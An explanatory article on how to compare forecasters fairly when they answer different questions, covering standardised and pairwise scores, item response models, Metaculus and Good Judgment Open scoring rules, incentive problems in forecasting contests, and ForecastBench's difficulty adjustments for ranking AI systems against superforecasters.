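The organisers told participants to aim for the lowest average Brier score on the questions they chose. A participant who took this literally had a reason to skip very uncertain questions, since even a perfect forecaster expects a poor score on them. Each year the organisers put the top 2% of the ranking into elite teams and called them superforecasters.

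### Correcting for skipped questions

The simplest correction is to compare people only on questions that all of them answered. The 2023 paper *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation* does this with models that predict COVID-19 deaths. It keeps only models that made at least 90% of the forecasts, then counts only the forecasts that every remaining model made. The comparison is fair, but it discards a lot of data when people skip often. If each forecaster answers a random third of 300 questions, two forecasters will share about 33 questions, three about 11, and five about one.

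Standardising keeps all the answers. For each question, one compares a forecaster's score with the average score of everyone who answered, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely those scores vary:

standardised score = (average score − forecaster's score) / standard deviation.

In this version, higher scores are better and zero is average. A forecaster with a poor Brier score on a hard question can still get a good standardised score if others did worse. But forecasters are compared only with others who chose to answer the same question, so the average is harder to beat when only strong forecasters attempt it. Some public platforms, including Metaculus, use related scores that compare forecasters with the crowd.

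Dividing by the standard deviation also stops the score from being proper. Suppose half of a large crowd gives an event a 5% chance and half gives it 15%. If the event does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it does happen, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.7225, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The formula shrinks differences between forecasters nine times as much when the unlikely outcome occurs. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% can expect a standardised score of 0.23 by reporting 10%, and 0.93 by reporting 1%. Subtracting the crowd's score without dividing avoids this problem. The flaw may have done little harm in the project, because the participants' stated goal was a low Brier score. But anyone who used the formula to reward pundits would encourage them to exaggerate.

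A third approach is to fill in the missing scores. Karvetski and colleagues score each forecaster every day that a question is open, using their latest forecast. For days before someone's first forecast, they fill in the median score of those who had already answered. They then average the daily scores and standardise the result. This removes most of the benefit of waiting until the answer is nearly known. Suppose the median score is 0.20 on each of the first 90 days of a 100-day question, and someone joins for the last 10 days and scores 0.01 on each. Their average for the question is 0.181 rather than 0.01.

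One Good Judgment Project analysis accounts for questions a forecaster never answered by multiplying their average standardised score by the share of questions they answered. This is the same as giving every skipped question a zero, which is the score for an average performance. A forecaster who averages 0.5 on 40 of 100 questions gets 0.2, while one who averages 0.3 on 90 gets 0.27. The adjustment rewards good forecasters for answering more questions, but it also lets weak forecasters bring their scores closer to average by skipping them.

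Pairwise comparison avoids inventing scores for questions that a forecaster skipped. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of models, some of which missed dates or places. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* explains that errors tend to be smaller when there are few cases, so a model that ran mainly in quiet periods would look too good. The method is usually credited to Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) sets out the steps. For every pair of models, average each model's scores over the forecasts that both made, then divide the first model's average by the second's. A model's overall result is the geometric mean of its ratios, which is the *n*th root of the product of its *n* ratios. If lower scores are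 better, a result below 1 means the model did better than its competitors overall. Pairs with no forecasts in common are left out, so the scoringutils paper advises keeping only models that made at least half the forecasts. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) applies the method to Brier scores for estimates of which virus variants are circulating.

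The table compares three imaginary forecasters who belong to a larger crowd. The first five rows are Brier scores.

| | Crowd average | Crowd standard deviation | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | skipped | 0.01 |
| Question 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | skipped | 0.04 |
| Question 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Question 4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | skipped | 0.25 | 0.36 |
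| Question 5 | 0.46 | 0.10 | skipped | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| **Raw average** (lower is better) | | | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| **Standardised average** (higher is better) | | | −0.83 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| **Standardised, skips count as zero** (higher is better) | | | −0.50 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| **Pairwise result** (lower is better) | | | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Ana has the best raw average and Ben the worst, although Ana did worse than the crowd on every question she answered and Ben did better on every question he answered. All the adjusted scores put Ben first and Ana last. The scores on question 3, the only one that all three answered, give the same order, but a ranking based on one question would be worth very little.

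### Item response theory

The corrections above adjust for difficulty but otherwise treat all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, drops that assumption. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the example of a very easy maths problem, which can separate two weak students but not a moderate student from a strong one, because the latter two will both get it right.

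A common version of the theory gives the chance that a person answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates people just above that difficulty from people just below. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 3, someone one unit more able has a 95% chance and someone one unit less able has a 5% chance. If *a* is 0.3, their chances are 57% and 43%, so a right answer is only weak evidence of high ability.

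Forecasts are probabilities and not right or wrong answers, so Bo and colleagues adapted the formula. They rounded each forecast to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, which leaves six possible Brier scores on a yes/no question. In their model, the chance that forecaster *i* gets score *s*ₖ on question *j* is proportional to

exp[*a*ⱼ(1 − *s*ₖ)(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ − *ρ*ₖ)].

Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and each possible score has an adjustment, *ρ*ₖ, that is the same for every question. Good scores become more likely as expertise *θ* rises, and this increase is faster on questions with high discrimination. The model estimates every forecaster's expertise and every question's difficulty and discrimination together, starting from the assumption that expertise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

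Under this formula, the ranking of people who answered the same questions depends only on the sum of their Brier scores, weighted by each question's discrimination. Difficulty affects the ranking only when people answered different questions. Suppose one question has a discrimination of 4 and another 0.5. Dana scores 0.04 on the first and 0.64 on the second, while Eli scores 0.36 and 0.16. Eli has the better plain average, 0.26 against 0.34, but Dana's weighted sum is 0.48 and Eli's is 1.52, so Dana ranks higher.

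The weights make sense because a question on which strong and weak forecasters do equally well adds only noise to the ranking. In the data Bo and colleagues used, discrimination ranged from 0.04 to 10.43, so the most heavily weighted question counted about 260 times as much as the least.

This can give little weight to questions with surprising outcomes. The model fitted 22 of the 157 questions poorly, and their discrimination averaged only 0.3, compared with 2.29 for all questions. These included 13 of the 32 questions where the status quo changed, but only 7 of the 120 where it held. If nobody could have foreseen those changes, giving these questions little weight removes luck from the ranking. But if a few people foresaw them for good reasons, it also removes some of the best evidence of skill. This could decide the ranking of a pundit whose reputation rests on having predicted one crisis.

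### Difficulty that falls as the deadline nears

A question about whether leaders will sign a treaty by 31 December is usually much harder in June than on 30 December. Bo and colleagues gave each question a single difficulty, in effect an average over its lifetime. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (2016), had instead let it change. In their model, the easiness of a question with *t* days left is

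*b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)e^(−*b*₂*t*),

where *b*₀ is its easiness far in advance, *b*₁ is its easiness at the end and *b*₂ sets how quickly one gives way to the other. They applied this to 241 forecasters and 133 questions, and all but one of the questions became easier over time. A bad forecast made months ahead therefore costs less than the same forecast made the day before.

Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their ability measure has the drawback of not being proper. They compare it to absolute error, which encourages people to exaggerate their confidence. The forecaster it ranked highest often gave extreme probabilities, while the one with the best average Brier score was more cautious. They found this treatment of bold forecasts appealing, but it would be a poor basis for judging public forecasters, who already have reasons to sound too certain.

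### How much the adjustments helped

Bo and colleagues mainly tested their model on 157 questions and 241 very active forecasters, 91 of whom were superforecasters. Only 8% of answers were missing. The researchers compared the superforecasters with the others using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Cohen's *d* was 2.09 for the model's expertise estimates and 1.55 for average Brier scores, so the model's estimates separated the groups more clearly. But the organisers had chosen the superforecasters using Brier scores from the same tournament, so this is not an independent test of who was skilled.

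Predicting later accuracy is a better test of the estimates. Of the 241 forecasters, 130 also took part in the fourth year. Expertise estimates from the first three years explained 39% of the variance in their fourth-year Brier scores, and their past Brier scores explained 37%. The corresponding correlations are about 0.62 and 0.61, a tiny difference given that, with 130 people, each has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. Someone picking forecasters for the fourth year would have done almost as well using the plain average.

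But these 130 people had answered nearly all the questions, so their raw averages were already fair. An adjustment for skipped questions had little to correct, so the test can't show how much it would help in the full tournament, where two-thirds of the possible forecasts are missing.

In the same comparison, the ability measure of Merkle and colleagues explained only 7% of the variance in fourth-year Brier scores. It was designed to measure something other than a low Brier score, so a weaker link is unsurprising, but the result shows that a more elaborate method can predict much worse than a plain average.

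Merkle and colleagues had a more encouraging result with short records. They took a tenth of the forecasters, hid all but ten of each person's forecasts, estimated their ability and compared these estimates with others based on 66 new forecasts. The average rank correlation was 0.48 for Brier scores, 0.59 for standardised scores and 0.73 for their model. Because each method's estimates were compared with later estimates from the same method, the correlations show that the model's rankings were more stable, not that they were better at identifying people with low Brier scores.

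Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied much sparser records from a later IARPA tournament. In its first season (2018), 326 volunteers answered an average of only 14 of 188 questions. The researchers compared simple standardised scores, a statistical model that also adjusted for timing, and an item response model that adjusted for timing. Predictions based on past performance correlated at 0.28, 0.36 and 0.41 respectively with accuracy on 64 later questions. Both more complex methods did significantly better than the simple one, but did not differ significantly from each other. The measure of later accuracy was also adjusted for timing, which probably favoured those two methods.

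Himmelstein and colleagues also used the estimates to give better forecasters more weight in a crowd average. On the 0-to-2 scale, the crowd's Brier score was 0.271 without weights. It fell to 0.251 with weights based on simple standardised scores, 0.240 with the timing adjustment and 0.238 with item response theory. Most of the benefit came from having any reasonable measure of skill, and they described the further gains from sophisticated methods as marginal. For a reader with a commentator's record, whether the comparison is fair therefore matters more than which statistical model to use.

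### Whether forecasting skill lasts

A fair ranking helps in choosing whom to believe only if skill persists, as it did in the Good Judgment Project. Karvetski and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next, and past accuracy predicted later accuracy better than anything else they tested. But they used the version of the score that counts skipped questions as average, so the correlation is partly due to active people staying active.

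Himmelstein and colleagues found weaker persistence when they split the questions from their first season into two halves. Correlations between the halves were 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the method. In the second season, paid participants answered about 55 questions each, and the correlations rose to 0.54 for simple standardised scores and 0.60 for the version adjusted for timing. Part of the rise may come from having more answers per person, which reduces the effect of luck.

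In the first season, until more than 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts someone had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. Public forecasters often have fewer than 40 gradable predictions. Cotra's survey for 2025 had eleven questions, so even a perfectly fair score on it would be a weak predictor of how well Cotra will do next time.

### Choices that the simulations left out

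To test their model on records with more missing answers, Bo and colleagues simulated 300 forecasters with known expertise and deleted 20% to 80% of their answers. In some runs they deleted answers at random, and in others they deleted more from weaker forecasters. With complete data, the correlation between true and estimated expertise was 0.97. With 80% of answers missing, it was still 0.88 when the deletions were random and 0.85 when weaker forecasters lost more answers.

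But in these simulations, whether someone skipped a question depended at most on that person's overall skill, never on the question. Bo and colleagues say that real forecasters tend to choose questions they find easy or know something about, which the simulations left out. The researchers also generated the answers from their own model, so the simulations could not test what happens when its assumptions are wrong.

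Choosing questions that are easy for everyone is a less serious problem than choosing questions that are easy only for oneself, because the model can estimate a question's difficulty from other people's answers. But the model has a single number for each person's expertise. If an average forecaster knows North Korea well and answers only questions about it, the model would rate that person as strong on every subject. Merkle and colleagues suggest modelling people's tendency to respond alongside their ability, and allowing for several kinds of ability, but both require more data and more assumptions.

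A score may not need to remove every effect of question choice. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that choosing which questions to skip can be a sign of skill, and it is useful to know the limits of one's knowledge. If the North Korea specialist keeps to that subject, a high score is a fair guide to their next forecast, but it would be misleading for a forecast about something else, such as the price of oil.

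### The need for overlap

All these comparisons need some connection between the forecasters, but it can be indirect. If Ana and Ben had both skipped question 3 in the table, they would have had no questions in common, but each would still have shared questions with Cleo. Ana's average Brier score was 2.6 times Cleo's on questions 1 and 2, and Ben's was 0.72 times Cleo's on questions 4 and 5. We can therefore estimate that Ana's Brier scores are 3.6 times Ben's, by dividing 2.6 by 0.72.

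On question 3, which both answered, her score was only 1.6 times his. The indirect estimate is higher partly because Cleo did better relative to the crowd on the first two questions than on the last two. Comparing two forecasters through a third works only if the third is about equally good on both sets of questions, so many links are much safer than one. Merkle and colleagues recommend giving newcomers some practice questions that everyone has answered, or keeping a committed group who answer every question.

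If no chain of shared questions connects two groups of forecasters, their answers alone can't separate ability from question difficulty. Suppose ten experts answer only questions about nuclear weapons, ten novices answer only questions about football, and both groups have an average Brier score of 0.20. The experts may be better forecasters who faced harder questions, or the groups may be equally good and their questions equally hard.

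Statistical software may still produce a ranking of all twenty people. Bo and colleagues suggest that item response theory can compare an analyst who follows car makers with one who follows telecommunications companies, even though they answered none of the same questions. This depends on their assumption that all the forecasters come from one population with the same distribution of expertise. In the example of experts and novices, that assumption treats the two groups as equally good on average before any scores are considered. Other methods, such as ForecastBench's question fixed effects, also need shared questions or further assumptions.

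Nothing links Marcus's predictions for 2025 to Cotra's survey answers either. Other forecasters could link them by giving probabilities for both lists, but Marcus would still have to give probabilities of his own.

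## Scoring against the crowd on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open

Anyone can join Metaculus or Good Judgment Open and answer as many or as few questions as they like. Good Judgment Open is the public site of a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Both sites handle unanswered questions mainly by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question, which adjusts for difficulty without item response theory. But people who know they will be compared with a crowd may change which questions they answer and what they forecast.

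### Three scores for one question

Good Judgment Open runs on software from a company called Cultivate Labs. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, set out the relative Brier score that the software used in November 2020:

relative Brier score = (1/*T*) × Σ (own Brier score − median Brier score).

The sum covers the days on which the person had a forecast in place, and *T* is the number of days the question was open. The median covers everyone with a forecast that day. Days before the person's first forecast add zero, the same as matching the median. The scale is Brier's original one, from 0 to 2. A negative result means the person did better than the median.

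Metaculus uses the log score instead. If *p* is the probability someone gave to what actually happened, the formulas for a yes/no question in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* are

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1)

Peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *p* for everyone else).

Metaculus uses a Baseline score and a Peer score, and higher is better for both. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a constant 50%, which scores 0, while certainty in the right answer scores 100. The Peer score compares a forecast with other forecasters' predictions, so the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. Metaculus averages both scores over the life of the question and counts time without a forecast as zero.

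Suppose three people forecast whether a company will release a new model by June. They answer on the first day and never update their forecasts, and the company releases the model on the last day.

| | Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) | Relative Brier (lower is better) | Baseline (higher is better) | Peer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 20% | 1.28 | +0.96 | −132.2 | −124.2 |
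| Gus | 60% | 0.32 | 0 | +26.3 | +40.5 |
| Hana | 80% | 0.08 | −0.24 | +67.8 | +83.7 |

Gus's relative Brier score is 0 because he is the median forecaster. His Peer score is well above 0 because it compares him with an average, which Fay's bad forecast pulls down. If Hana had joined halfway through, her scores in the last three columns would be half as large.

Like a raw Brier score, the Baseline score doesn't adjust for a question's difficulty. A perfect forecaster can expect +71 on a question with a 95% chance of resolving yes, but only +3 on one with a 60% chance. The other two scores are close to zero whenever everyone agrees, no matter how easy the question is.

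### Questions that end early

The two sites also differed in how they treated questions that end early. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question was open, so if a one-year question ended after two weeks, those two weeks counted as much as a full year would have. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that this makes the score improper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a no after a year. A forecaster who knows this gets the best expected score by saying 74% instead of 10% for the first two weeks, and 0% afterwards.

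Metaculus divides by the scheduled length instead. Its example is an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast this week is therefore a 24% chance of being fired by the end of the year. Forecasting 99% this week would raise the expected Baseline score from +36 to +68 without the correction, but lowers it from +56 to +48 with it. However, people who are right about an early event get a small score, which confuses new users.

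Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the matter during the IARPA tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it. The company's in-house site for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. The flaw matters for AI forecasts because many questions about AI milestones can resolve early only as yes.

### Leaderboards and short records

Metaculus introduced the Baseline and Peer scores with two leaderboards, one for people who answer many questions and one for people who research a few closely. The Baseline leaderboard adds up scores, which favors people who answer many questions. The average Baseline score on yes/no questions was +13 as of November 2023. At that average, someone who answers a thousand questions gets 13,000, while a specialist who averages +50 on a hundred questions gets 5,000.

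The Peer leaderboard uses an average, which creates the opposite problem. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their plain average, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then tried requiring 30 questions, and all the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. Raising or lowering the minimum only replaced them with other people who had barely passed it. Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions that score zero to short records.

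According to its *Medals FAQ* as of June 2026, Metaculus adds up a person's Peer scores and divides the sum by their total coverage. Coverage is the share of the time a question was open during which the person had a forecast in place, so 50 questions at half coverage count as 25. If total coverage is below 30, Metaculus divides by 30 instead. Someone who scores +60 on each of five questions, with full coverage, therefore gets +10 and ranks below someone who averages +20 on forty.

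A ranking without such padding can look very different. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose now-closed platform also used Cultivate's software, ranked people by their cumulative relative Brier score, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). On RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard in September 2024, 17 of the top 20 forecasters had answered three questions or fewer, and 12 had answered only one. The forecaster in third place scored −0.76 on a single question, while the one in sixteenth totaled −0.39 over 19 questions. Readers of a leaderboard like this one should check how many questions each forecaster answered before considering the rank.

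### When a forecaster should stay silent

Sempere and Lawsen also worked out which questions a forecaster should skip to protect an average Brier score. If a forecaster averages 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, any question with a true probability between 10% and 90% will worsen that average in expectation. Even a perfect forecaster expects to score *p*(1 − *p*) on a question with true probability *p*, which is 0.09 at 10% and 90% and more in between.

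A forecaster with an average score of 0.09 will worsen it by giving any answer between 30% and 70%, whether or not the event happens. An answer of 30% or 70% scores 0.09 at best, and every answer in between does worse. An answer of 40%, for example, scores at best 0.4² = 0.16, when the event does not happen.

Forecasters with better records have more questions to avoid. For someone who averages 0.04, the two ranges widen to about 4% to 96% and 20% to 80%. So the people whose views on uncertain questions would be most useful have the strongest incentive to stay silent.

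Subtracting the crowd's score reduces the penalty for answering hard questions, because the crowd does badly on them too. But a forecaster who wants a low average relative Brier score should still skip any question on which they don't expect to beat their own average. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have relative scores of −0.05 or better. Suppose the crowd gives a disaster a 5% chance, and a good forecaster knows that it will not happen. Answering 0% beats the crowd by only 0.005 on the 0-to-2 scale, so this useful correction makes the forecaster's average worse.

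### Hunting for crowd errors, or copying the crowd

An average of crowd-relative scores therefore rewards people for answering only where the crowd looks badly wrong. Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, defended relative scores in a comment on *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020). He wrote that forecasters have a reason to answer where they can improve the crowd forecast, "which is exactly what we want". He added that getting people to take part had been a much bigger problem than how they picked questions.

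Roesch is right if the aim is an accurate crowd forecast, but his reply is weaker when it comes to identifying the best forecasters. Two equally good forecasters will get different average scores if one spends more time looking for neglected questions, and someone who checks the crowd's forecast and finds it correct gets no credit.

Summing scores removes most of the reason to skip questions, since any question with an expected gain raises the expected total. Metaculus's Peer leaderboard works like a sum for people with short records and like an average for everyone else. Someone with +20 on each of ten questions has a leaderboard score of 200/30 = 6.7, and one more question at +5 raises it to 6.8. Someone with +20 on each of forty questions has a score of 20, and the same extra question lowers it to 19.6.

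But a sum can also reward people for copying the crowd on questions they know nothing about. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the Brier score of the crowd's average forecast is always at least as good as its members' average score. If a site compares people with that average score, copying can only help. One of the two, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying, under a points system that Metaculus has since replaced.

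Copying the crowd can still improve a forecaster's ranking in a Metaculus tournament, which depends on the sum of Peer scores, but it gains nothing under Cultivate's relative Brier score. Suppose a fourth person had copied Gus's 60%, the median forecast, when the question about the new model opened. That person would have got a Peer score of +27, or 0 if the company had not released the model. Their relative Brier score would have been 0 in both cases, the same as for skipping the question, as Roesch pointed out. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that the crowd forecast is hidden on many tournament questions for an initial period to prevent copying.

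Any score that compares people with each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or less of the questions they answered. One reported commenting less after realising that it was better for them not to share. Pundits, by contrast, publish many reasons but few probabilities.

### Prizes for rank

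As in MacKay's football contest, a prize for coming first can reward exaggeration even under a proper score, because only the order of the scores matters. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one question. One believes the probability is 80% and the other says 90%. If the first says 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

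The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data science site Kaggle said that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much forecasters gain by distorting their forecasts. They ran a ten-question tournament 10,000 times with four kinds of forecaster. Some were skilled and honest, some were skilled but made all their forecasts slightly more extreme, and some were skilled but moved the one forecast nearest 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. The rest were unskilled. Those who gambled on a single question were the most likely to reach the top five, and the honest ones were the least likely, behind even the unskilled. The gain was smaller in another simulation, which used five questions with numerical answers. A perfect forecaster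 among 30 players finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time when distorting two answers.

Longer tournaments reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but they don't guarantee honesty. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a forecaster who is much better informed than her rivals can gain by reporting less extreme probabilities than she believes. Suppose she knows that every event has a 90% chance, while everyone else says 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins as long as more than 70% of the events happen, but reporting 70% lowers that threshold to 60%.

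This example shows that honesty is not always the best strategy in a long contest, but the gain from dishonesty can be tiny. With 32 questions, the honest forecaster already wins more than 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be approximately honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about what the other will say.

### Aldous's paradox

Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a large contest may not be one of the best forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated 300 people answering 100 questions. The best knew the true probabilities, the worst were off by 30 percentage points on every question, too high or too low at random, and the rest were spread evenly in between. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate person, and the most accurate people never won.

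The most accurate people make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so together they have about the same chance of winning as one of them would alone. The less accurate people make different errors. Most of them do worse as a result, but with so many of them, a few will happen to err towards what actually happened and outscore the most accurate. In a contest between only two people, the more accurate one usually wins. In the same model, someone who knows the true probabilities beats someone who is off by ten points 87% of the time.

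Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25 in total, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. Among 300 forecasters whose errors range from 0 to 30 percentage points, Aldous expects a winning score of around 23, which the perfect forecaster can't reach.

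The effect depends on having some nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, so that even the best were off by 5 to 15 points, the better forecasters again became the most likely to win, though they won less often than one might expect. His model also assumes that people's errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so there are fewer distinct guesses and less chance that one of them is very lucky. The result is still a good reason to distrust a reputation based on one year's best record, since thousands of people make predictions about AI and the public learns the names of the few who did best.

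### Remedies and their costs

A lottery can restore honesty. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make the truth strictly the best answer, so they give each person a chance of winning that depends on their score. With *n* people and one question, that chance can be

(1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) / *n*.

In the example of 80% against 90%, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80%, and 49.4% if she says 95%. But the prize often goes to the wrong person. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 90% has only a 51.5% chance of winning.

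A contest can reduce this problem by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the proof that forecasters do best by reporting honestly in this version requires that news about one question would not change anyone's forecast on another. Questions about AI progress rarely meet that condition. Roesch said that Cultivate had tried random prizes and found them somewhat helpful, but Monroe and colleagues report that contests seldom use the new designs.

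As of August 2026, Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each person's summed Peer score, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. In a 21-question student contest that RAND ran with Metaculus, the top five prizes ranged from $927 to $615, so first place paid only about 50% more than fifth. Metaculus calls its method essentially proper when there are enough independent questions, but squaring still favours risk in a short tournament. A certain total of 20 becomes 400 when squared, while an even chance of 0 or 40 averages 800.

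Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring forecasters to answer every question, or filling in the crowd median for any they skip. Either rule would remove the benefit of picking easy questions. But requiring every answer would discourage participation, which Roesch already considered the main problem, and filling in the median would stop rewarding people for answering first. Their proposal to keep winners anonymous would remove the reputational reward for winning, but sites might then have to pay more to attract forecasters. None of these remedies would work on pundits, who have no organiser to enforce the rules and need people to know their names.

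### Predictions without a crowd

Forecasters on open platforms can show how they did relative to others. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety lists its members' records on its *Team achievements* page, which gives Sam Glover's Brier score on Good Judgment Open as 0.228, next to a median of 0.309. His score means little by itself, but comparing it with the median shows that he did better than a typical forecaster.

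No such comparison is possible when a pundit predicts something that nobody else has put a number on. Suppose the pundit gives an event a 95% chance and it happens. The pundit's Peer score would be about 0 if the crowd had also said 95%, and +64 if the crowd had said 50%. The Baseline score is +93 in both cases, and it is the only one of the three scores that anyone can calculate without a crowd forecast. The lack of a crowd therefore helps a pundit who makes safe predictions, because those predictions look as impressive as bold ones.

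Without a crowd forecast for comparison, a pundit who makes bold predictions loses credit, because after the event it is hard to prove that others had doubted it. There are still good reasons to predict where there is no crowd. Someone has to raise a question first, and that person can't have copied a crowd's forecast. Pundits who want credit for boldness could ask a few informed people for their probabilities at the time of the prediction and publish those next to their own. Asking afterwards doesn't work nearly as well, since people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it.

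## Comparing forecasters who share no questions on ForecastBench

ForecastBench gives AI systems a new set of 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, ranks them on the same leaderboard as a group of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. Today's leading AI systems didn't exist then, so they and the humans have no questions in common. Comparing them depends entirely on adjusting for question difficulty, which makes ForecastBench a good test of the limits of such adjustment.

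### From shared questions to separate ones

Half the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain month than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

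At first, humans and AI systems answered the same questions, so raw Brier scores were enough to compare them. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) show a joint leaderboard based on 422 dataset questions and 76 market questions. Raw scores were no longer enough as newer systems joined. In autumn 2025 the best AI system was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, which had answered none of the superforecasters' questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) acknowledges this and calls the comparison "fully extrapolated" through other models.

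Raw average scores would be nearly useless for this comparison, because scores depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven AI models' Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model, though seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* attributes a smaller share, 62%, to question difficulty.

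### Question fixed effects

For dataset questions, the institute assumes that each Brier score is a sum of three parts:

score of forecaster *i* on question *j* = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ + noise.

Here *α*ᵢ is the forecaster's effect, which is lower for better forecasters. The question fixed effect, *γ*ⱼ, is how much question *j* raises or lowers everyone's score. A computer finds the values of *α* and *γ* that best fit all the scores at once. The adjusted score is then

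average of (score − *γ*ⱼ) over the questions the forecaster answered + average *γ* over all questions.

Adding the average back puts the result on the Brier scale without changing the ranking. In this imaginary example, lower scores are better.

| | Question 1 (2024) | Question 2 (2024) | Question 3 (2026) | Question 4 (2026) | Raw average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.06 |
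| Older AI | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Newer AI | – | – | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The human team is ahead after adjustment, even though the newer AI's raw average is half theirs. The older AI answered every question, and the 2026 questions were much easier for it. If we set its effect to zero, the question effects are its own scores, which average 0.11. The humans beat it by 0.05 on each question they answered, so their adjusted score is 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.06. The newer AI beat it by only 0.02, so its adjusted score is 0.09.

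This indirect comparison works only if the linking forecaster was equally good in both years. An AI model's knowledge stops when its training ends, so it may get worse at predicting current events as it ages. Suppose this made the older AI's score 0.02 worse on each of the 2026 questions. Those questions would look 0.02 harder than they were, so the newer AI would look 0.02 better than it was. The humans' true lead would then be 0.05 instead of the estimated 0.03. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, reports that the institute limits this problem by not using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data ends.

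### The market price as a measure of difficulty

Market questions don't need this kind of estimate, because each has a price that works as a forecast. On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of its market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 20% and a forecaster says 30%, the forecaster scores 0.15 better than the market if the event happens (0.49 against 0.64) and 0.05 worse if it doesn't (0.09 against 0.04). Market prices in effect link the humans of 2024 to the AI systems of 2026, because both groups can be compared directly with the market.

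The institute told Dominus that systems on this leaderboard can use search and other tools, so the current price is the right standard for them. It also wanted forecasters to rank above the market only if they had outperformed it. Another advantage is that the difficulty estimates are stable. Over five days in August 2026, none of the 2,987 market questions changed in difficulty on the main leaderboard, while all of them changed on a second leaderboard where the institute estimated difficulty from forecasters' scores.

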